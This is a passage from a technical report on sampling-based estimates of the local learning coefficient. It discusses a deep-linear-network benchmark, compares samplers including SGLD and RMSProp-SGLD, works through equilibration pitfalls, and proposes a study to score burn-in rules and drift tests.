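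Another of their experiments tracked the estimated LLC over training. As a deep linear network learns, its loss can pass through a series of plateaus, and the rank of the product of its weight matrices rises with each drop. The estimated LLC rose along with these drops, even though each estimate used only 100 steps. The researchers made every checkpoint an exact minimum by replacing the training outputs with the checkpoint's own outputs. This avoids the negative estimates that a slope in the loss can cause, but real checkpoints are not normally exact minima.

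### Exact values at two kinds of points

Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, removed the ambiguity about the true LLC. It relies on *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024), in which Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi classify weight settings by the ranks of all products of consecutive layers. Settings with the same ranks have the same LLC, so Hitchcock and Hoogland can choose the ranks and then generate weights to match.

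The tests use two kinds of optimal weight settings, special and generic. Special settings are the most degenerate, and their LLC equals Aoyagi's minimum. The networks tested at these settings have about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Generic settings have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Computing their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which becomes impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 parameters.

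The benchmark compares five samplers:

- SGLD uses one step size for every weight.
- RMSProp-SGLD divides each weight's step size by the typical size of its recent gradients.
- AdamSGLD does the same and also averages the gradient over recent steps.
- SGHMC gives the weights momentum and slows them with friction.
- SGNHT also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction as it runs.

For each setting, Hitchcock and Hoogland ran each sampler on 100 networks, with one chain of 50,000 steps per network and again a 90 per cent burn-in. They repeated this over a range of step sizes and recorded the relative error and the share of runs that failed numerically.

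Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where it did. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and had a better combination of average error and scatter. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000.

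An average error of zero at one step size is weak evidence that a sampler works. If the estimate rises smoothly from too low at small steps to too high at large ones, it must pass through the correct value somewhere. Accuracy across a wide range of step sizes is much stronger evidence, and more useful to researchers who don't know the correct value.

On the smaller networks, the samplers behaved differently at the two kinds of points:

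| Sampler | Special parameters | Generic parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with more scatter | Accurate |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Similar accuracy, with more scatter | Accurate and more precise |
| RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | At most slightly too high, with more scatter | Consistently too high, with less scatter |

SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Larger steps did little to fix SGLD's low estimates at special parameters and caused more numerical failures. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the high estimates from the two adaptive samplers. They chose the step sizes for their average accuracy, which requires knowing the answers, so the comparison shows how well each sampler can do after ideal tuning.

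### Getting the order right

Researchers often only need to know whether one checkpoint has a higher LLC than another. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compute an order preservation rate, the share of network pairs that the estimates rank correctly. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD again did well over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks.

For both samplers, the order of the LLC estimates became reliable at smaller step sizes than their values did. A chain that is too short to give accurate values can therefore still give the correct order, which supports the common practice of comparing LLCs. However, the networks in the benchmark vary a lot in size and rank. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run may differ by much less, so their order is easier to get wrong.

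### What preconditioning changes

RMSProp-SGLD is a preconditioned sampler. For weight i with gradient g_i, the program keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient and uses the step size

ε_i = ε/(√v_i + a)

where a is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. The same ε_i scales the gradient, the penalty and the variance of the noise.

This can shorten equilibration considerably. Suppose mini-batch noise dominates the gradients and its variance is proportional to the curvature h, as in the earlier gradient-noise calculation. Then ε_i and the relaxation time are both proportional to 1/√h, so a 10,000-fold range of curvatures produces only a 100-fold range of relaxation times. The benefit is smaller if the soft directions are mixtures of many weights, because the method can only rescale weights individually.

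Furman and Lau showed the effect of preconditioning on a ReLU network. Multiplying one layer's weights by a factor and dividing the next layer's by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes some directions far stiffer than others, so plain SGLD would need extremely small steps. With a preconditioner set by hand to undo the rescaling, the LLC estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. In practice, the sampler has to estimate the right scaling from the gradients.

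Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on one attention head of a four-layer transformer. RMSProp-SGLD gave more consistent LLC curves across step sizes and fewer spikes in the loss. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned non-numeric values, while SGLD could return plausible ones with no obvious warning. Nobody knows the head's true LLC, so the evidence that SGLD's values were wrong is that they were inconsistent across step sizes.

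A visible failure at large steps is useful, but it does not help a researcher notice that a chain is too short. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* uses RMSProp-SGLD with 1,800 burn-in steps and 200 draws for one set of models, and those chains still need a check for slow directions. In an image reconstruction example from *Preconditioned Implicit Midpoint Langevin Sampling for Non-Smooth Bayesian Imaging* (2026), chains from eight different starts had an ordinary R-hat of at most 1.002 for every pixel, but split diagnostics showed that the average over the whole image was moving slowly.

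### A correct LLC from weights that have not equilibrated

The benchmark results show that an LLC estimate can be accurate long before the weights reach their stationary distribution. With the step size that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks and γ = 1, a flat direction needs about 50 million steps to relax, a thousand times the length of the chain. The last column of the table above shows that free weights moved at most 0.07, while the penalty alone would let them spread to a standard deviation of 1, so the weights stayed close to w* because the chain was short, not because of the penalty. An estimate of a quantity that depends on position along the flat directions could still have been badly wrong.

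A correct estimate can also come from errors that cancel. The smallest case is a network with two layers of width 1 and a target of zero, whose loss is w₁²w₂² for inputs of unit variance. Its LLC is 1/2. Cai derives an approximate formula for what a perfect sampler would measure on this loss when the penalty is centred at zero:

1/2 − 1/( ln(16nβ/γ²) − 0.577 )

With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, this is about 0.425. A sampler with steps large enough to inflate the estimate by 18 per cent would return 0.5 and score better than a sampler with no error. This correction should be negligible in wide networks with LLCs in the thousands, but step-size error and incomplete equilibration can still offset each other in those networks.

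### A flat trace with 41 per cent missing

Special parameters can produce a misleading loss trace. For example, a hypothetical network with 10 layers of width 1,000 has 10 million weights, and with a target of rank 250, its LLC is about 373,000. Quadratic directions contribute 219,000 of this. The other 154,000 comes from a part of the network that the target doesn't use, a product of ten 750 × 750 blocks that all start at zero.

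The blocks affect the loss only through their product. While they spread freely, the average squared product grows as the tenth power of the step number, so it stays negligible for a long time and then rises abruptly. A rough calculation treats the blocks as independent random matrices and ignores their interaction with the other weights. With unit-variance inputs, ε = 0.00000002 and nβ = 72,000, the LLC estimate develops as follows:

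| Step | Quadratic directions | Unused blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 218,000 | 0 | 218,000 |
| 10,000 | 219,000 | 0 | 219,000 |
| 20,000 | 219,000 | 300 | 219,000 |
| 30,000 | 219,000 | 18,000 | 237,000 |
| 37,000 | 219,000 | about 150,000 | about 370,000 |

Between steps 3,000 and 20,000 the trace is practically flat and would pass any drift test, but the estimate is 41 per cent too low. With half the step size, a chain of 50,000 steps would end before most of the rise.

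This late rise may help explain why SGLD's estimates are low at special parameters. The step has to be large enough for the unused blocks to spread in time, but larger steps make the stiff directions unstable. The squared distance from w* would grow steadily while the loss stayed flat.

### What a linear network leaves out

In other respects, the benchmark networks are probably easier to sample than transformers. Hitchcock and Hoogland build the weights from random rotations and a mild random stretching. With rotations alone and equal-variance inputs, the non-zero curvatures at a special parameter take only two values, one N times the other. Stretching widens the range somewhat. Trained networks can have a long tail of small but non-zero curvatures, which slow equilibration in the three-direction example. A sampler can therefore pass the benchmark without being tested on soft quadratic directions.

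Deep linear networks also lack some forms of degeneracy. At every optimal setting, their LLC equals half the number of independent constraints on the weights, which in general is only an upper bound. For the loss w⁴, the single constraint w = 0 gives a bound of 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that researchers must account for this when applying the results to other networks.

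More varied test cases may become available. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) derives learning coefficients for three-layer ReLU networks as well as deep linear ones. Exact values for a transformer still cannot be calculated.

Giving the benchmark's input coordinates different variances would add soft directions, because the loss would be steeper in some directions than in others. The LLC would stay the same as long as every variance is above zero. If the variances ranged from 1 down to 0.001, then with the settings above, a first-layer direction tied to the input with the smallest variance would need about 340,000 steps to relax. A 50,000-step chain would recover only about 13 per cent of that direction's contribution. Researchers could adjust the range of variances until the benchmark's curvatures resemble those of a real network.

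### Scoring burn-in rules and drift tests

With these networks, researchers could test the methods in this report as directly as they test samplers. A study could work as follows:

1. Generate 100 networks with known LLCs, some with unequal input variances.
2. Run several chains on each network for at least ten times the usual length, and record the full loss at intervals, the mini-batch loss and the squared distance from w*.
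3. Keep the long runs whose final average agrees with the exact LLC at more than one step size. Use that average as the reference.
4. Cut the traces to realistic lengths and apply every burn-in rule and drift test to the shortened versions.

The fair reference for a burn-in rule is the same chain's long-run average, because the rule can remove the influence of the starting point but cannot correct step-size error. The exact LLC is still needed to detect long runs that have themselves stopped on a false plateau.

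The natural scores for a burn-in rule are the root-mean-square error of its estimates relative to the reference value and how often its 95 per cent confidence interval contains that value. Clark and colleagues scored their nine rules this way on artificial series. The comparison should include a fixed 90 per cent burn-in, because that is the current practice.

Drift tests need a different score because they give a pass or fail result. One could call a shortened trace unsettled if its average differs from the reference by more than, say, 5 per cent, after allowing for random error. The study would then count how often each test passes an unsettled trace and how often it rejects a settled one. Researchers should set the thresholds on one set of networks and report results on another, since any test can look good if its threshold is tuned on the same networks used to score it.

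Researchers in other fields already set burn-in automatically and test samplers against a known or carefully computed reference. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026), which fits models of how materials deform, lengthens the burn-in until Geweke's test passes. It then evaluates each sampler by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is impractical to estimate over millions of weights, but the error in the LLC could replace it.

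A brief literature search in December 2026 found no study that scores burn-in rules or drift tests on deep linear networks. Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Lau and colleagues needed less than 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for each run, so a single chain ten times as long on each of 100 networks would take at most about 250 GPU-hours.
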